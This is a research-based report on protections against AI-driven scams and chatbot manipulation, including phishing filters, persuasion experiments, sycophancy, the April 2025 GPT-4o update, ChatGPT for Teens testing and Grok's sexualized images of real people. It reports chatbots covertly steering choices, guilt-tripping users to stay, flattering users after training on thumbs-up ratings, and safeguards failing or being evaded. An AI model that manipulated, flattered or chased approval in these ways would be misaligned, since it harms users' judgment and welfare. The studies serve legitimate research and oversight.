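Spam filters work before the user has to judge anything. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and in 2015 it said that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. Google's figures don't separate out AI-written phishing. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors* cites laboratory tests in which one detector was 96% accurate on a small set that included AI-written phishing and another was 99.7% accurate on a broader set. Attackers who can test their emails against a filter will probably get more of them through than these results suggest.

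Filters are practical because their false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one email in 1,000 is phishing. A person with the 11.2% false-alarm rate found in the *NEST-Phish* experiment would flag about 112 legitimate emails for every phishing email received. At Google's false-alarm rate, a filter would misclassify one legitimate email for every two phishing emails.

Software that detects deepfakes isn't yet as dependable. On one of the video sets that Hashmi and colleagues used, earlier research found that detectors were 87.5% to 97.5% accurate, while people were 63.3% accurate. But in *Is this real?*, people did better than the algorithm on videos, partly because it tended to label real ones as fake. Guo and colleagues note that detectors often do worse on fakes from generators they weren't trained on.

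Two-step login asks anyone signing in for a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Google has offered it both as an option and by default, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active accounts had switched it on. Google then began to enroll people automatically, and in February 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by 50%. If two-step login prevents half of break-ins, leaving it to users would have prevented less than 5% of them.

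Google's result had no control group, and the company started with people who already had working recovery details, so the effect on everyone else could differ. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 5% and 50%. The type of second step also matters. In research that Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the phone stopped 99% and 90%, and physical security keys stopped all of them. A second step can also lock out the account's owner, which is the equivalent of a false alarm. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked for it.

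Two-step login doesn't protect a grandparent who is tricked into sending bail money. A phone can help by listening to the call for signs of a scam. Google began offering this on Pixel phones in the United States, with the analysis done on the phone itself. But the feature was off by default for calls when it launched, so owners had to switch it on. They also had to heed its warning during a frightening conversation. There seem to be no independent figures on how many scams it catches or how often it interrupts honest calls.

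Banks can step in even when the victim fully believes the scam. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the victim time to calm down or speak to a relative. It is unclear how much fraud these delays prevent or how many legitimate payments they hold up.

### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

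Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it takes everyone time every day, while the harm it prevents falls on a few. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is about one second per user per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

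The strongest reply is that some victims lose much more than ten hours. The FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 averaged about $40,000 each. If one person in 1,000 lost that much in a year, the expected loss would be $40 a person. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, avoiding that loss would be worth two hours a year, or about 20 seconds a day. That is more than Herley's one second, but it assumes the advice removes all the risk. Advice that cuts the risk by a tenth, as the hospital's training roughly did, would be worth two seconds a day, which is too little time to examine every message, voice and picture.

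Another reply is that careless users endanger other people. A hospital employee who gives away a password may expose thousands of patients' records and suffer none of the harm. The hospital therefore has good reason to care more than its staff do, but that doesn't make the training work any better. Ho and colleagues conclude that technical protections are probably a better use of the money.

A few vigilant people can also protect others. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, employees could report suspicious emails with a button, and enough of them did so throughout the 15 months to reveal new phishing campaigns quickly. Once somebody has reported an email, the company can remove it from everyone else's inbox, which gives the other employees a passive safeguard.

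### Habits that are worth the effort

Herley's argument is strongest against advice that applies to every message, and much weaker against habits that people need only on the rare occasions when someone asks for money, a password or a login code.

The best of these safeguards is to hang up and call back on a number the user already has, such as one on a bank card or in the phone's contacts. This takes a few minutes, perhaps several times a year. It doesn't require the user to spot the fake, so better voice clones won't make it less effective. A number the caller supplies is no use because it may lead back to the scammer. Families can also agree on a secret word to verify a caller's identity in case they can't reach the real person.

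A password manager is worth setting up because it fills in a password only on the correct website. If it doesn't offer the password on a page that looks like the bank's, something is probably wrong, and the user can tell without inspecting the address.

Calling back is still an active safeguard, and its weakness is that people may not do it. Scammers create panic so that people won't stop to think. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam callers even after saying they were suspicious. If a bank holds the payment, the customer has another chance to call back.

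## Can users resist manipulation by a chatbot?

Manipulation by a chatbot can be hard to resist because users have to notice it with the same judgment it is influencing. If a chatbot convinces someone that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she believes it and doesn't feel deceived. A phone scammer has to ask for money at some point, and the victim can then hang up and call a number they trust. With a chatbot, there is often no such moment, and the user has no similar way to check.

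A user may enjoy talking to a manipulative chatbot, which is rarely true of reading a phishing email. A chatbot may also talk to the same person every day for months, so it could shift their views in steps too small to notice. Lange (2026) writes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users can't see a developer's training data or tests, so they can't check whether the system is working in their interest. They can change settings, withhold personal information or leave, but none of this protects them from choices the developer made for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

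These are reasons to expect vigilance to fail. How badly it fails depends on the kind of influence and on whether researchers study people in a paid experiment or in everyday use.

### Political persuasion in experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points more on a 100-point scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one model a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

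The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to present facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

These effects aren't all harmful, since changing one's mind because of accurate new facts is not manipulation. But about 30% of the factual claims from the most persuasive setups were wrong, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

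People are also bad at telling which claims are false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI against human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI lost its advantage over the debaters, who had by then been coached, when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

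In a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Persuasion can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and behavior were unrelated, so an experiment that measures only opinions is a poor guide to what people will do.

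### Political persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

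Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), which would have changed a vote on the policy by about 1 percentage point and is small enough to be due to chance. The single open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, which would have changed the vote by about 21 percentage points.

The hidden instruction had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. Even people who did receive the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068, as a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up, which counts against the fear of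 slow, unnoticed drift, at least over two months and on this issue.

The trial's design could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they deliberately kept their instruction restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. The trial is still the best available evidence on everyday use, and it suggests that the large effects found in the laboratory greatly overstate the danger of covert political persuasion.

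### Steering what people choose

The result is less reassuring about other kinds of influence. A chatbot can try to change someone's politics only when politics comes up, but shoppers ask for recommendations, and each request is a chance to influence what they buy.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

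| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Showing sponsored books first made little difference, but the conversation changed people's choices, and most people didn't notice.

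The harm in this case was small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The same technique would matter much more if the user were choosing a loan or a medical treatment.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested choices with clearly harmful options, though only in imaginary situations. Their 233 participants rated one good option and three bad ones, talked to an assistant, and rated the options again. In emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, people shifted toward a harmful option in 42% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim and 13% when it was neutral. In financial scenarios, the rate was about 60%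 with a hidden aim and either 28% or 36% with a neutral assistant (the paper gives both). Adding a list of psychological tactics to the assistant's instructions made no clear difference to these rates, so a company wouldn't need special expertise to manipulate users this way.

Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative assistant still found it helpful. At most 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being prompted.

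### Flattery and goodbyes

A chatbot has even more opportunities to flatter a user than to make a sales pitch, because it can agree with the user about anything. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

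Those rates are from 2025 and may have changed, since developers have replaced many of the models. The effect of flattery on people is less likely to have changed. Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again.

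This was one short conversation, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. But it shows why users can't rely on their own impressions to detect manipulation, since people in the study gave higher ratings to the advice that had distorted their judgment.

Companion apps can also manipulate a user's feelings directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular companion apps. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?")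 or curiosity ("Before you go, there's something I want to tell you").

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so the increase may amount to a few more messages. Curiosity and anger kept them in the conversation, not enjoyment. The tactic evidently annoyed some people who answered it anyway, so recognizing it did not protect them.

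The audit tested real apps with a simulated user, and the experiments studied real people in staged chats. Neither shows how much extra time lonely users spend on these apps over months, the figure that would matter most.

### Do labels and reminders help?

People can see that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people could easily tell that the single open conversation was an attempt to persuade them, yet it changed their views ten times as much as the hidden one. A safeguard therefore has to change what people believe or do, but several common ones seem to change only what they notice.

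**AI labels** inform people without protecting them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy. Some participants saw a label saying that AI wrote it, some were led to think that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI.

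**Reminders that the chatbot isn't human** tell most adults what they already know. Participants in the book experiment knew they were using a chatbot. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, mentions the online community r/MyBoyfriendisAI, whose members are attached to their chatbots and clearly know they aren't human. A reminder may matter more to a young child or to someone who believes the chatbot is conscious.

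**Accuracy disclaimers** warn users that an answer may be wrong but don't identify which part. Users still have to tell true claims from false ones, which participants in the debating experiment failed to do. A disclaimer can prompt someone to look up a dose or a date, but it does little against flattery, because no one can look up whether "you did the right thing" is true.

**Break reminders** interrupt users but leave the decision to them. OpenAI added a warning about overuse to ChatGPT in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The closest evidence on whether such prompts work comes from TikTok, which introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers that they could dismiss by entering a passcode. Company documents made public through a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024 showed that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A reminder might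 work better in a conversation than in a video feed. But a companion app can also undo its own reminder, because a user who heeds it will often say goodbye, and the app can then use guilt or curiosity to keep them talking.

### Warnings and lessons about persuasion

Warning people that a chatbot may be set up to manipulate them protects them better than a label saying what it is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that would argue against their political views, some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%, and didn't significantly reduce their trust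 in AI in general. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect.

This is the strongest evidence for an active safeguard against manipulation, and the safeguard takes almost no effort. The size of the benefit is less certain than the headline suggests. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by about 8, so the reduction would be closer to a quarter than a half. But that 8-point average is very imprecise.

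The warning also appeared immediately before the conversation, to participants who were paid to be attentive. Nobody knows whether it would still work on the hundredth viewing. If users took it in only one time in five, a 48% reduction would shrink to about 10%. An honest vendor might display the warning, but a company that is steering its users has no reason to do so.

The book experiment was less encouraging. Participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books carried a label. They detected more of the promotion, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the true reduction was 12 points, about the largest reduction consistent with the data, most of the promotion's effect would remain. A warning may work better in politics because people already have an opinion that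 the chatbot argues against, whereas someone looking for a novel has no position to defend.

Flattery is probably even harder to warn users about, because the chatbot is agreeing with them and a warning would have to make them suspicious of praise when they most want to believe it. It is more practical for users to give the chatbot a standing instruction to be critical, which ChatGPT's settings allow. They only have to do this once, but it will appeal mainly to people who already distrust flattery.

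Longer lessons can help too. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had some participants play a language model in training, including examples of how it learns to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to talk them out of their money, or recommended a hotel. The lesson lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would.

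The study was small, and its result was barely statistically significant. Participants faced the chatbot straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The trained group was also somewhat less likely to give to charity, which suggests that part of the effect was general resistance rather than better judgment. The hospital's phishing course shows what can happen when busy people have to take such a lesson at work.

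### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, then reversed the change for everyone within days. The episode shows how a vendor can act against manipulation in ways that users can't.

OpenAI updates a model's personality partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new score weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

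Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. There were signs of trouble before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

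Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who were given the new version also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

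The users who tried the update first did not work as a safeguard, because they were in effect judging whether they liked being flattered. Their approval helped cause the problem during training and then hide it during testing.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. None of them had to read a warning, change a setting or know there was a problem to get these fixes.

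The faulty version didn't stay in use for years, as the early airbags did, but it reached everyone in about a day. The fix only restored the earlier version. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested later that year, including OpenAI's, still sided with users much more often than people did.

OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. This safeguard still depends on the company acting on the results.

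### Does manipulation pay?

A vendor that can remove a harmful default may also profit from keeping it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots, as it does on social media. Companion apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions and extras when people spend more time on them. The findings on flattery support the Center's argument, since people trust a sycophantic model more and want to return to it. If the vendor trains its next model on users' ratings, that model will tend to be more sycophantic, even if nobody intended it.

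OpenAI met this pressure when it tried to make ChatGPT less effusive. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5, which had a more muted tone, and users objected so strongly that the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", according to New York Times reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Times also reported that the company had overruled concerns about the spring model from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

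OpenAI later set February 13, 2026, as the date for retiring GPT-4o. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, and many of them protested. They are probably among the users most attached to an agreeable chatbot, so they are the most likely both to need protection from it and to resent that protection.

However, a company that manipulates its customers risks losing them, and some evidence suggests that customers do mind. In the eight-week trial, people whose assistant had been slipping in political arguments found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, especially when the message was needy or coercive. After the April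 episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and less to immediate reactions.

But these are mostly people's statements about what they would do. In the eight-week trial, the people who said they were less inclined to continue had sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant just as much. Perhaps they would have left later, or the payments kept them there.

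A company's reputation also suffers only when people notice and dislike what its chatbot does. Concern for reputation should therefore protect users fairly well from a companion app that begs them to stay, but poorly from a shopping assistant that most customers think is impartial. It may even encourage flattery, because users trust a chatbot more when it flatters them.

Fear of exposure still gives users some protection, even when few of them notice manipulation. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book dropped from 61% to 41%, so a company that has to be discreet persuades fewer people. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could raise the risk of exposure by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have changed. This is more promising than asking each user to keep watch, because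 a few auditors can compare thousands of answers, while a user sees only their own.

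## How reliable are developers' built-in protections?

In 2026, outsiders ran large checks of this kind on two widely used chatbots. Testers sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers, and found that some protections held and others failed. Researchers also sampled the pictures of real people that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made for users. Grok's protections against undressing people in photographs were too weak to stop it from making millions of sexualized images in under two weeks.

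### Layers of protection

A model that runs on the vendor's own computers usually has several layers of protection. The innermost is training, in which the developer teaches a model that can already write to refuse some requests and redirect others. For example, someone who mentions self-harm gets support and a hotline number instead of a method. OpenAI's written rules for its models set further limits for users under 18. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, these limits prohibit first-person sexual role-play, even when it isn't explicit, and any claim by the chatbot to be conscious.

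Classifiers, the filters around the model, scan what the user types, what the model writes, or both. They can block an answer or change how the system handles the request. For example, The Decoder describes a "safety router" in ChatGPT that sends emotional requests to more restrictive models.

Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, and it can lead to a ban. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

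Age prediction determines which rules apply. OpenAI's system estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT, what they talk about and the age they gave.

Several layers are better than one because a harmful request has to get past all of them. If training failed on 5% of harmful requests and a filter missed 10%, and the two failed independently, only 0.5% would get through (0.05 × 0.10). In practice they often fail together, since a request that sounds innocent enough to get past the model may well get past the filter too. People trying to evade safeguards look for such requests and can keep trying until they find one.

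Age prediction doesn't fit this multiplication. If it mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, every rule meant only for teenagers stops applying at once.

### How testers examined ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is the ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions, classifiers and settings, which OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI promised that parents would get new notifications about eating disorders and that the chatbot wouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

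The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. It then rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

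The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) names OpenAI among Common Sense Media's funders. The institute says it alone controls its findings, and OpenAI's money would be more likely to soften a verdict than to make it this harsh. A campaigning group may also have reasons to be harsh, so the individual results deserve more weight than the overall rating.

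### What held and what failed

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. After the launch, it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

It was worse at detecting when a teenager needed help from someone else. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe harms.

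Some results got worse after the launch. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports the institute's figures for prompts that its clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource. The share of ChatGPT's answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the user to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. More than three-quarters of the later answers named no hotline, so the "one in four" figure must also count other kinds of referral.

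These declines are evidence against the claim that the teen version brought stronger protection in a crisis. They don't prove that it made ChatGPT worse, since OpenAI may have changed other parts of the product in the same weeks.

The institute also saw no improvement in how ChatGPT talked about friendship, although OpenAI had promised a chatbot that wouldn't encourage dependence. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

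**Parental alerts** produced the most alarming result. On more than a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent, testers talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. In all its testing, the institute received four alerts, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, though four alerts are too few to be sure. If so, parents are least likely to get an alert when a teenager first mentions a crisis, which is also when they are least likely to know about it already.

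Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged 251 of the prompts to warrant a crisis resource. OpenAI did not necessarily miss 249 alerts, because a single alert could cover a whole conversation, and a message may call for a hotline number without being serious enough to tell a parent.

**Age prediction** failed every time the institute tried it. Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT's answers took this into account, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

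### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says most of the alert tests may have finished before the accounts were fully linked. It checks that the adult is the teenager's parent, which can take several hours, and has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the link is active. Common Sense Media responds that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and Fowler writes that failures continued "well beyond" the delay OpenAI described. The delay could explain some of the missing alerts but probably not all of them. It also means that a parent who links accounts on the evening of a crisis may get no alerts until the next day.

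Fried reports that OpenAI deliberately relies on several signals to judge a user's age and can take up to two weeks to decide. In the meantime, it gives the user some added protection, though less than the teen version offers. OpenAI has good reasons not to act on one statement, since a novelist or a parent asking on a child's behalf might also write "I am 13". The institute's test lasted only a week, and testers posing as teenagers may not have imitated a teenager's hours and habits, which the system also considers. The test therefore shows that a child can spend at least a week in the adult version, but it does not show that the system never works.

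The test also can't measure the overall accuracy of age prediction, which depends on how often the system misses minors and how often it flags adults. If 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, a system that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version and leave 10 minors in the adult one. A stricter system would miss fewer minors but misplace more adults.

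OpenAI also says its own, much larger data show that ChatGPT displayed hotline information to users under 18 more often during the period. Both sides could be right about hotlines, because the number of times ChatGPT shows one will rise if more teenagers bring up self-harm, or if OpenAI recognizes more users as teenagers, even if ChatGPT misses a larger share of crises. To answer the institute, OpenAI would have to publish the percentage of cases warranting a referral in which ChatGPT made one.

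OpenAI does not seem to have announced fixes for these problems by early December 2026.

### Which protections need a parent?

The protections that failed include both passive and active ones:

| Feature | Who has to act | Result in the institute's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing sexual role-play | Nobody | Held |
| Refusing instructions for self-harm | Nobody | Generally held |
| Crisis referrals | Nobody, until the teenager has to follow one up | Missed more than one in four |
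| Age prediction | Nobody | Never moved the adult-registered accounts |
| Safety alerts | Parent and teenager link accounts; the parent then responds | None on more than a dozen new accounts |
| Study Hours | Parent or teenager sets them | Teenagers could easily leave them |

During Study Hours, new chats start in a mode that guides students through a problem instead of solving it. When a parent had set the hours, the mode still offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time, and a teenager could leave the mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. OpenAI told Axios that it had intended students to be able to leave because it designed Study Hours to be flexible, so parents who expected the setting to keep their child in the mode would have misunderstood it.

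A safety alert protects a teenager only if the teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the system recognizes the danger, and the parent sees the alert and knows what to do.

Parental controls look fairly common in surveys. In a 2025 Family Online Safety Institute survey of 1,000 parents, 51% said they used them on their child's tablet, 47% on their child's smartphone and 35% on a game console, according to MadeForMums' *Fewer than half of parents use parental controls on their kids’ devices*.

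Figures for individual apps are far lower. In 2024 Snapchat and Discord gave the US Senate data showing that fewer than 1% of parents used their tools, according to *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. At the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report that Social Media Today quotes.

Parents may exaggerate in surveys, and some of the company figures are several years old. But much of the gap probably comes from the difference in effort. A parent can set up controls once for a whole phone, while app controls usually require a separate setup for each app. ChatGPT's controls are app controls, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to their use. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own figures.

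If 10% of at-risk teenagers had linked accounts, even a perfect alert system would notify parents in only 10% of crises. That would fall to 1% if only 1% had linked accounts.

Better publicity would help only partly. When Ipsos (2023) asked parents why they didn't use such tools, only 29% said they didn't know about them, while 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions. That trust may be reasonable for how long a child spends on videos, but it is less relevant if the child is hiding an eating disorder.

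Parents who do link accounts face a different risk. They may ask fewer questions if they assume that no alert means all is well. Economists raised the same worry about medicine caps.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owns. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly.

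*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

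The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted men and children and estimated that there were about three million sexualized images over 11 days. It classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

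Both estimates count sexualized images, whether or not they were illegal. The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and consent could not be established for either count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate. Even so, the scale was new, given that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

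### What the restrictions changed

On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images generated. The theory was that people who had given card details would be easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted this because users could give false details and use temporary payment methods.

In mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's public account for pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

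After these changes, nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The security company Malwarebytes summarizes the results. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), including 31 where the reporter had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), a drop small enough to be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so developers were already able to build chatbots that refuse them.

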